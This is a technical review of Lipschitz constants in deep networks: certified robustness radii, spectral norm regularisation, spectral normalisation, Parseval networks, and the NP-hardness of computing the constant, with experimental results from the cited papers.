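# Lipschitz constants and spectral norm regularisation in deep networks: bounding how outputs and explanations respond to input changes

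## What a Lipschitz constant is and how it limits the effect of a perturbation

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance, wherever the input started and whichever way it moved. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down such an inequality in 1864 in a study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). In deep learning, the constant measures how sensitive a neural network is to its input. A small value can help to prove that slight tampering with an image will not change the class the network assigns to it, so researchers try to compute the constant and to keep it small during training. One common method, spectral norm regularisation, penalises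 the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Many people also hope that a network with a small constant will give more stable explanations of its answers, though this is harder to ensure.

A feedforward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies an activation function. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Convolutional layers also fit this description, because sliding a small filter across an image is a linear map. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on labelled examples are mostly right, but ordinary training does not require the scores to change slowly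 between an image and others close to it.

A network's outputs often change sharply in response to small changes in its input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a different label. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. On AlexNet, a photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a network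 on noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst case, which is what a Lipschitz constant bounds.

The constant is also relevant to attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the slope of the winning score with respect to each pixel.

### The constant as the largest stretch

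Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of length, which here is Euclidean unless the text names another. With another norm, the same network has a different constant. When the inequality has to hold for all inputs, L is the global constant. The local constant covers only pairs within some neighbourhood of a given input, so it is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. For example, the function x² has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant between 0.9 and 1.1 is 2.2. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, computed local bounds that were tighter than the global ones on several examples.

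Calculating L requires derivatives. The Jacobian of a network at x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and for a single output it is the gradient. When x changes slightly, the change in the output is approximately the Jacobian multiplied by the change in x. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has a spectral norm of 3.

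The Lipschitz constant L is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches at any input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for a network with a single output, and the same reasoning applies to many outputs. Along a straight line from x to x′, the total change in the output is the sum of the changes over many tiny steps. The Jacobian at each point stretches its step by at most its spectral norm, so the total change is at most the largest of those norms times the distance from x to x′. L is therefore no bigger than the largest norm. It is also no smaller, because at a point where the Jacobian has norm s, a tiny step in the direction it stretches most changes the output by almost exactly s times the length of the step. A ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists, but they fill no volume and can be left out when finding the maximum.

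The gradient of a score therefore cannot be longer than L. However, L does not limit how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, which depends on curvature. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

### Multiplying the layers

Nobody can check the Jacobian at every possible image. The layers, on the other hand, are easy to deal with one at a time. If g has constant L₁ and f has constant L₂, then g turns a change of length d into one of length at most L₁d, and f turns that into one of length at most L₂L₁d. The composition therefore has a constant of at most L₁L₂. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix (the bias drops out, since it is the same for both inputs), and ReLU has a constant of 1, since clipping two numbers at zero never moves them further apart. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs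 this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖,

which is the product bound. Similar rules cover other architectures. If a layer adds its input back to its output, as in a residual network, the constant is at most 1 plus that of the layer. Luo and colleagues give 1 for the tanh activation and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The attention layers of standard transformers are the awkward case, since over unrestricted inputs they have no finite constant.

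Szegedy and colleagues carried out this analysis on AlexNet to help explain adversarial examples, which they described in the same paper. For each fully connected layer, they used the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For each convolutional layer, they used a Fourier transform to split the convolution into separate small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and took the largest norm among them. The norms were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Although no single norm exceeds 11, their product, which the paper does not print, is about 793,000. They treated max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, as adding nothing to the bound. This is correct when the patches do not overlap. The later *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) includes an extra factor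 of √n when an entry falls into n patches.

A bound of 793,000 allows for adversarial examples but does not prove that any exist, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. The product bound assumes that every layer stretches by its maximum at once, which requires each layer's output to lie along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they multiply both coordinates by 10, so the true constant is 10. The gap can be much larger in real networks. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a bound of 2,510 for AlexNet's convolutional part, where the largest ratio in samples was 0.0073. Scaman and Virmaux showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that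 computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers. Szegedy and colleagues also conceded that their analysis could not explain why one network's adversarial examples so often fool another. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which is close to the spectral norm penalty that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017.

### From the constant to a certified radius

An upper bound on L is useful once we know how far the scores must move to change the prediction. F(x) is the vector of class scores, and y is the predicted class. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, F(x) contains the scores before that step. The margin M is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes.

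Now add a perturbation δ to the input. The score vector moves by some Δ, and by the definition of L the length of Δ is at most L‖δ‖. For a rival class j to overtake y, the gap between their two scores has to close, and the gap changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the most damaging choice puts all the movement into these two scores, in equal and opposite amounts: y falls by ‖Δ‖/√2 while j rises by ‖Δ‖/√2. The gap then shrinks by √2‖Δ‖, and no other choice shrinks it more. Every rival starts at least M behind, so none of them can catch up as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than M. In other words, the prediction cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

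r = M / (√2 · L).

This is the certified radius, and Tsuzuku and colleagues proved it in this form.

If the top two scores are 5 and 2 and L is 10, the margin is 3 and the radius is 3/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.21. A perturbation of length 0.2 can move the score vector by at most 2. In the worst case, the top score falls to about 3.59 and the second rises to about 3.41, so the prediction does not change. A perturbation of length 0.212 could bring both scores to about 3.5.

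The proof still holds if an upper bound replaces the exact L, though the radius shrinks. An underestimate of L would invalidate the proof. The certificate also takes little computation, because L is computed once per network and the radius for a new image then requires only the scores that the network already produces.

Bounding the difference between two class scores directly often gives a slightly tighter bound. If the last layer computes the scores with weight vectors w_y and w_j, their difference changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, times the length of the perturbation. When two classes have similar weight vectors, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the difference changes less. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this bound in their experiments.

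The radius certified this way can be far smaller than the perturbations an attack needs to change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the two on a small convolutional network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, about enough to cover a change of one grey level (out of 256) in nine pixels. The attack algorithm DeepFool needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97, roughly eighty times as much. They estimated that the product bound was about 40 times larger than the true global constant, that using the local constant instead of the global one would gain only a factor of 1.13, and that a factor of 1.82 would remain. These estimates are rough because they used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, which may be higher. Still, most of the gap seems to come from multiplying the layers' constants.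 When they trained the same network to have large margins relative to its bound, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the perturbations the attack found were typically only 1.72 times the certified radius.

### Why the constant needs the margin

A small L alone does not make a classifier robust. Suppose we divide all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 by scaling down the weights and biases of its last layer. The Lipschitz constant also falls by a factor of 1,000, but the order of the scores stays the same for every input. The predictions therefore don't change, and every adversarial example remains at the same distance. The radius given by the formula doesn't change either, because the margin and L have fallen by the same factor. In the worked example, the scores would be 0.005 and 0.002, L would be 0.01, and the radius would still be about 0.21.

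A small Lipschitz bound guarantees the absence of adversarial examples only if it is small compared with the margin, a condition Szegedy and colleagues left out when they wrote that small bounds give this guarantee. Comparing two networks by their Lipschitz constants alone also ignores the margin.

A large margin does not show that a prediction is robust unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph for two classifiers. One is an ordinary ResNet-56, a residual network with 56 layers. Its margin is 10.2 at the photograph but drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The other classifier is designed to have a constant of at most 1. Its certified radius is 0.24, meaning that no shorter perturbation can change its prediction, even though the corresponding margin is only about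 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

### What a certificate does not prove

A certified radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within that radius, so the prediction may still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign with a wide margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every input within the radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the right answer at the time of use, and no current method comes close to that. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

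The certificate proves nothing about perturbations larger than its radius. The network may be robust to much larger ones, as the gap between 0.012 and 0.97 suggests, or it may fail on ones only slightly larger.

The guarantee also holds only for the norm used to measure the perturbation. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but changes many pixels, so the Euclidean distance to the original will usually be far larger than any radius mentioned here. A different norm needs its own constant, and the √2 changes too. For the max norm, which measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single pixel, Luo and colleagues' general formula gives M/(2L), with L also measured in the max norm.

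A Euclidean radius guarantees a much smaller max-norm radius for images with many pixels. A perturbation that changes each of 784 pixels by t has Euclidean length 28t, so the median radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues reached protects against a change of only 0.036 in every pixel. They report that Kolter and Wong, using the same network but a much slower method designed for the max norm, could certify more than 94% of examples against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

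## Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on spectral norms

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training but did not test the idea. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) turned it into a training method in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. They wanted networks that generalise, meaning that they do nearly as well on new data as on the data they learned from, rather than networks that resist adversarial attacks. They hypothesised that a network does worse on new images when small changes to those images move its output too much. They were also concerned about training spread over many processors, which requires large batches of examples at each step, because large batches tend to produce networks that generalise poorly.

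### From local linearity to a penalty

The argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. At a given input x, applying the ReLUs of layer k has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D_k, with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on (its number is positive) and a 0 for each unit that is off. Unless x lies exactly on a kink, a small enough change to it switches no unit on or off. Near x, the network is then a fixed matrix plus a constant, and the matrix is the Jacobian:

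J(x) = D_K W_K … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Each D_k has a spectral norm of at most 1, so the norm of J(x) can never exceed the product bound, ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖. For Yoshida and Miyato, the main attraction of this bound was that it does not depend on x. They wanted J(x) to be small at the test images, which nobody has during training, and lowering the bound limits J(x) everywhere. They therefore added this term to the average loss:

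(λ/2) × (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is on the sum of squared norms, but a small sum also keeps the product of norms in the bound small. If the squared norms of K layers add up to S, the product of the norms is at most (S/K)^(K/2). For eight layers, the product is at most 16 when the sum is 16, and at most 1 when the sum is 8. The sum also simplifies the calculation, since the penalty's gradient for one layer involves only that layer's matrix.

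### The gradient and the training loop

Any matrix W is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the σᵢ are its singular values in decreasing order and the uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of length 1. The vector v₁ is the direction that W stretches most, and W turns it into σ₁u₁. As long as σ₁ is strictly larger than σ₂, the gradient of σ₁²/2 with respect to W is

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

If the two largest singular values are equal, the gradient does not exist, but numerical error makes an exact tie so unlikely that Yoshida and Miyato ignore the case.

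Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. The penalty's part of that step subtracts ηλσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from W, which multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves every other singular value unchanged. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, which Yoshida and Miyato used in some of their experiments, the penalty reduces the largest singular value by 0.1% in each plain gradient step. The gradient of the loss may increase it again, so the norm settles where the two effects balance.

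Computing all the singular values at every step would take too long, so Yoshida and Miyato approximate the largest one by power iteration. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write out the procedure in full. It starts from a random vector v and repeats two operations:

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.

The estimate of the spectral norm is σ = uᵀWv. Each round multiplies the part of v that lies along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling, so the part along v₁ gradually comes to dominate. For the matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, one round makes the first coordinate of v 36 times larger relative to the second, and the estimate is soon very close to 3. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, a round would increase this ratio by a factor of only 1.07, and v would take far longer to converge.

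The 2017 paper leaves out the rescaling and gives the estimate as ‖u‖/‖v‖, presumably a misprint. After the update, v equals Wᵀu, which is about σ₁ times as long as u, so the printed ratio converges to 1/σ₁. In the example it would give 1/3 instead of 3.

The full training loop adds little to ordinary training:

1. Before training starts, draw a random vector v for each layer.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, as usual.
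3. For each layer, run one round of power iteration, starting from the v left over from the previous step.
4. Add λσuvᵀ to that layer's gradient, and update the weights.

One round of power iteration per training step was enough in Yoshida and Miyato's experiments. The weights change only slightly between steps, so the previous step's *v* is already close to the right direction. The penalty takes the same amount of computation for any batch size, because it depends only on the weights. For a convolutional layer with *a* input channels, *b* output channels and a kernel of *w* by *h* pixels, they arrange the weights in a matrix of *b* rows and *a*·*w*·*h* columns and penalise its spectral norm, which generally differs from the norm of the convolution itself.

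### Weight decay and Jacobian penalties

Weight decay, the standard way to keep weights small, penalises the sum of the squared entries of each matrix. This equals the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, so a step of weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor. Suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 0.5, and we apply either weight decay or the spectral penalty until the largest has fallen by 10%. Weight decay leaves 2.7, 0.9 and 0.45, while the spectral penalty leaves 2.7, 1 and 0.5. The product bound falls equally in both cases. Yoshida and Miyato object to weight decay because a matrix that shrinks its input in all directions may lose information the network needs, which makes the training data harder to fit.

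A Jacobian penalty adds up the squared entries of J(x) at each training input, so it directly penalises the network's actual sensitivity there instead of an upper bound. However, it does not explicitly limit sensitivity at other inputs, and its gradient requires differentiating the Jacobian with respect to the weights, which Yoshida and Miyato thought took too much computation to be practical. Gu and Rigazio had proposed a version that needs less computation because it penalises the Jacobian of each layer separately. If we ignore the activation functions, the Jacobian of a layer is its weight matrix, so this version becomes weight decay. Yoshida and Miyato therefore left Jacobian penalties out of their experiments, so we cannot tell from their results which approach works better.

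### Accuracy on new images

Yoshida and Miyato trained four combinations of network and dataset, using three convolutional networks: VGGNet, Network in Network (NIN) and DenseNet. Of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small colour images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and STL-10 has only 5,000 training images. For each combination, they used batch sizes of 64 and 4,096 and compared the spectral penalty (λ = 0.01) with weight decay (λ = 0.0001), no penalty, and a simple form of adversarial training. In the adversarial training, half of the loss comes from images shifted a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The table gives each network's test accuracy.

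| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Adversarial training | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.669 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 0.597 | 0.618 | 0.607 | 0.640 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.675 | 0.718 | 0.675 | 0.709 |
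| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 0.639 | 0.671 | 0.649 | 0.697 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.707 | 0.735 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 0.686 | 0.689 | 0.676 | 0.697 |

With large batches, the spectral penalty gave the best accuracy every time. The clearest case is DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where it reached 0.697, against 0.671 with weight decay and 0.639 with no penalty. With small batches the results were mixed, and weight decay was more accurate than the spectral penalty for both CIFAR-100 networks (0.718 against 0.709 for DenseNet, and 0.672 against 0.669 for NIN). The results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so a difference as small as the one for NIN may be due to chance.

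Yoshida and Miyato also claim that accuracy falls less with the spectral penalty than with the other methods as batch size increases. Their results support this only for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 0.012 with the spectral penalty and 0.047 with weight decay. On the other three combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell less with adversarial training than with the spectral penalty. The spectral penalty's advantage at a batch size of 4,096 is mostly due to its higher accuracy at the smaller batch size or to the other methods' lower overall accuracy.

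The generalisation gap is the difference between accuracy on training images and on test images. Yoshida and Miyato compared the smallest gap each method reached after its test accuracy passed a set threshold. The spectral penalty had the smallest gap in five of the eight settings. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with large batches, its gap was 0.051, less than half the 0.111 with weight decay. With small batches, weight decay again did better, with a gap of 0.080 compared with 0.095 for the spectral penalty.

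### Gradients, sharpness and singular values

To test their hypothesis about sensitivity, Yoshida and Miyato tracked the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input pixels while DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The norm fell on training images even though the generalisation gap was widening, but on test images it rose along with the gap. They concluded that a network should be insensitive around images it has not seen, and that a penalty acting at every input is a reasonable way to achieve this.

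The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient of the usual classification loss contains, as a factor, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it shrinks towards zero on images that the network labels confidently and correctly, and can stay large on images it gets wrong. The gradients on test images may be large partly because the network makes more mistakes there, and not only because large gradients cause mistakes.

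Yoshida and Miyato also tested the claim by Keskar and colleagues that networks generalise badly when training ends at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. (Curvature with respect to the input, which matters for explanations, is a different quantity.) Without a penalty, larger batches produced larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But the networks trained with the spectral penalty had the largest eigenvalues of all, although they generalised best. Yoshida and Miyato suggest that this is a matter of scale, because a change of a given size is proportionally larger when the weights are small.

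Yoshida and Miyato also plotted the singular values of one DenseNet weight matrix, chosen arbitrarily because the others looked similar. With no penalty, a few values were much larger than the rest. Weight decay and adversarial training lowered the values but left them uneven, while the spectral penalty made them nearly equal. This is because the penalty's gradient acts on the largest singular value until it falls to the level of the next one, then acts on both, and so on down the list.

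None of these experiments measured resistance to attack. Yoshida and Miyato include adversarial training only as a competing way to improve test accuracy. They report neither margins nor a Lipschitz bound for the trained networks, so their results do not show whether the penalty enlarged any certified radius.

### Spectral normalisation

A year later the same two researchers, with two colleagues, published a stricter method. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, were working on image generators. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training is often unstable, and they wanted to steady it by controlling the discriminator. Instead of penalising the norm of each weight matrix, they divide the matrix by it:

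W ← W / σ₁.

The layer then has a spectral norm of 1, provided the estimate of σ₁ is accurate. If every layer is normalised this way and the activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product bound for the whole network is also 1. With the 2017 penalty, the final norms depend on λ and on how strongly the loss opposes the penalty, so the bound has to be computed after training. Dividing by σ₁ also scales all the singular values by the same factor, so it does not flatten the spectrum as the penalty does.

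Miyato and colleagues judged the method by the quality of the generated images, which was as good as or better than with earlier ways of stabilising training. In classifiers, the usual loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so ordinary training tends to increase the weights. If every layer has a norm of exactly 1, the scores can change no more than the input does, which may be too little to fit the data. Later work on classifiers therefore often uses a looser limit.

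### Parseval networks under attack

The first of these methods to face adversarial attacks was published a month before Yoshida and Miyato's. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, try to bring all the singular values of each hidden layer close to 1, which amounts to making the rows of the weight matrix perpendicular to each other and of length 1. After each ordinary training step, they apply a small correction:

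W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With the small β used, about 0.0003, a value of 1 stays the same, larger values fall, and smaller ones rise, whereas weight decay would shrink the small values further. In residual networks, a weighted average of a layer's input and output replaces their sum, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of the combination at 1 or less. The last layer keeps ordinary weight decay.

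Luo and colleagues write that this procedure ensures a spectral norm of at most 1. That claim is too strong, because the correction pulls the singular values towards 1 without fixing them there. The measured values clustered tightly around 1, but a proof would need the actual norms.

Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the loss gradient. On CIFAR-100, with a perturbation about 1% as long as the image vector, the Parseval network classified 55.4% of images correctly, against 44.6% for an ordinary network with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation. The Parseval network was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 80.7% against 79.7%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures under attack were 81.8% and 76.6%.

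The advantage was smaller and less reliable for larger perturbations. When the perturbation was about 2.2% of the image's length, the Parseval network reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network 67.2%. A version that controlled the weight matrices but kept the usual sums in the residual layers did worse than the ordinary network, at 61.4%. Adversarial training helped far more at this size, raising the ordinary network to 84.9%. Combining the two methods did not always help. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored 39.6%, below both the Parseval network alone (41.2%) and adversarial training alone (51.8%).

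The attack was also weak, since it takes only a single step. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in this field, in which a defence works against known attacks but fails against a stronger or better-tuned one. The results show that controlling the singular values makes a simple attack less effective, but not how the networks would fare against an attack that takes many steps.

Another measurement is relevant to Yoshida and Miyato's objection to weight decay. In the third layer of a fully connected network trained with weight decay, 0.5% of the dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation in the layer's outputs, compared with 81.9% of the dimensions in the Parseval network. So weight decay did squeeze the data into very few directions. But adversarial training left the outputs just as compressed and still improved robustness, so losing directions is not necessarily harmful.

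### Normalisation combined with adversarial training

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, tested spectral control against a stronger, 15-step attack. They began with a problem similar to Yoshida and Miyato's. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on its training images, but much of that resistance does not carry over to new images. Their version of AlexNet, trained this way on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 99% of attacked training images but only 50% of attacked test images.

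To close this gap, they limited the spectral norm of every layer during adversarial training. Where Miyato and colleagues always divide by the norm, Farnia and colleagues only step in when the norm exceeds a limit β:

W ← W / max(1, σ₁/β).

A matrix with a norm below β stays as it is, which they found made training faster. They tried four to six values of β for each network and kept the one that worked best on a held-out set of 500 images. For AlexNet under the 15-step attack, the best β was 1.6.

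Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 50% to 62%, while accuracy on attacked training images fell from 99% to 92%. The other networks on CIFAR-10 also improved under this attack, a residual network from 49% to 55% and an Inception network from 53% to 58%. With ordinary training, AlexNet's accuracy on clean test images was 79% with or without the limit. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where adversarial training already left little to gain, the limit often made no difference. The limit required little computation compared with the attacks, adding about 5% to AlexNet's training time.

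AlexNet's accuracy on held-out images under attack was 60% with spectral normalisation, compared with 55% with weight decay, 54% with batch normalisation and 52% with dropout. Farnia and colleagues tuned the spectral limit, β, but reported only one setting each for weight decay and dropout, so a better weight decay setting might have narrowed the difference.

They also tried the limit without adversarial training. The network became more robust than an unconstrained one, but adversarial training alone improved robustness more, and the two together worked best. Spectral control therefore seems useful mainly as a regulariser for adversarial training and a poor substitute for it. This is consistent with their theory. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack on new data, and the part of the bound for the gap between training and new data grows with the product of the layers' spectral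 norms. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU, although networks with ReLU and a smooth alternative performed similarly in the experiments.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does much more than a penalty on the weights because the two methods act in different regions of the input space. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat around the images of each class and change steeply in the empty space between classes. These steep parts would make its global Lipschitz constant large, even though no images lie there. Roth and colleagues therefore expect a global penalty to have its largest effect where it is least needed.

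Their alternative is to penalise the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training input x by adding (λ/2)‖J(x)‖² to the loss. Power iteration works here too, with J(x) in place of W. Multiplying a vector by J(x) corresponds to a forward pass through the network's linear approximation, and multiplying by its transpose corresponds to a backward pass. An iterative attack works in much the same way, repeatedly running the network forward, sending a gradient back to the input and rescaling the result.

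The link becomes explicit if v is the unit vector that J(x) stretches most. Moving the input by a small distance ε along v changes the output by approximately εJ(x)v, whose length is ε‖J(x)‖. Then

‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε²‖J(x)‖².

The left-hand side is how much an attack changes the scores before the softmax, and the right-hand side is the spectral penalty times a constant. Training to reduce one therefore has nearly the same effect as training to reduce the other. The relation is exact if the perturbed input stays in the same linear piece of the network. Roth and colleagues extend it to other norms by replacing the spectral norm with a matching operator norm.

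Their equivalence covers adversarial training with a particular loss, which compares the scores for the clean and perturbed inputs, but not every form of adversarial training. Their experiments suggest that the connection matters in practice. Adversarial perturbations lined up with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and adversarial training reduced the Jacobian's singular values.

Penalising the Jacobian only at the training inputs has two drawbacks. Each input needs its own power iteration, so the penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training, whereas Yoshida and Miyato's method needs only one round per layer for the whole batch. A small Jacobian at the training images also guarantees nothing at other images, while a bound on the weights holds everywhere. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training cannot give a guarantee even around the images it trains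 on, because it only approximates the worst perturbation.

Another regulariser inspired by the Lipschitz constant did well under attack. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) plotted each network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and scored it by the area under the curve that lay above the accuracy of a naive guess. On ImageNet, their network scored 0.0053, 2.4 times the best earlier result. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.0197, against 0.0124 for an adversarially trained network, but it classified only 68.4% of clean images correctly, against the other network's 90.9%. It was more accurate than that network only under larger perturbations. Woods and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the regulariser.

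### The penalty's place in 2026

In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still list the Yoshida and Miyato penalty among the main ways to control a network through its weights, along with spectral normalisation and Parseval networks. But for certified robustness, researchers now mostly prefer to fix the bound in advance. Brau and colleagues report that by far the most common design uses only layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

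## Virmaux and Scaman's estimates of the constant

Most networks are built without a limit on their Lipschitz constant, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to estimate the constant after training. In their 2018 paper, Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is intractable in general and proposed two algorithms for bounding it from above. AutoLip extends the product bound to almost any network. SeqLip gives a smaller bound for sequential networks by accounting for how closely neighbouring layers align.

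### Why two layers are already hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even for a network with two weight matrices and one layer of ReLUs between them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

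Their proof uses a very simple network, which adds up its n hidden units to produce a single output:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + … + ReLU(a_n·x).

The vector a_k holds the weights of hidden unit k. The gradient at a given input is the sum of the vectors a_k for the units that are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient. To find it, we have to choose which vectors to add so that their sum is as long as possible.

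Suppose there are three units, with vectors (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The longest vector has length 3, and adding either of the others to it gives a sum of length only 2.24. But the second and third vectors add up to (−4, 0), which has length 4, the greatest length among the eight possible choices. A method that started with the longest vector and added others only when they increased the length would stop at 3. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ choices, too many to try.

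In algebraic terms, let σ be a list of n numbers, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The squared length of the sum is σᵀHσ, where H is the matrix of dot products between the vectors a_k. This is a convex quadratic function of σ. If we let each entry of σ take any value between 0 and 1, σ ranges over a hypercube, and the maximum doesn't change, because a convex function on a hypercube always reaches its maximum at a corner. Mathematicians already knew that maximising a convex quadratic over a hypercube is NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux start from any such problem in which H has full rank, factor H to obtain the vectors a_k, and build the network above from them. The square of the network's Lipschitz constant is then the answer to the original problem, so a fast way to compute the constant would solve all of these problems too. (Their appendix gives σᵀHσ as the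 spectral norm when it is the square of the norm, but the slip does not affect the proof.)

A choice of units counts only if some input turns on exactly those units. When H has full rank, the vectors a_k are linearly independent, so some input produces each pattern. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that networks of this form do not need H to have full rank. Let z be the longest sum of any subset of the vectors a_k, and take the unit-length input x = z/‖z‖. Each ReLU(a_k·x) is at least a_k·x and at least 0, so f(x) is at least z·x, which equals ‖z‖. Since f(0) = 0, the constant is at least ‖z‖. It is also at most ‖z‖, because every gradient is one of these sums.

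Linear independence also requires at least as many inputs as hidden units, so the 2018 proof leaves open whether the problem is easy for networks with few inputs. The kinks of n units cut a space of d inputs into at most about nᵈ regions, each with a single gradient. With 100 units and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, few enough for a computer to check them all. The number grows very quickly with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do much better than checking every region, given a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove nearly the same for the sum of ReLUs above. They also consider approximate answers. Known methods for these networks reach a relative error of ε in time that grows roughly like (1/ε)ᵈ, and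 under a similar assumption the exponent must grow with d.

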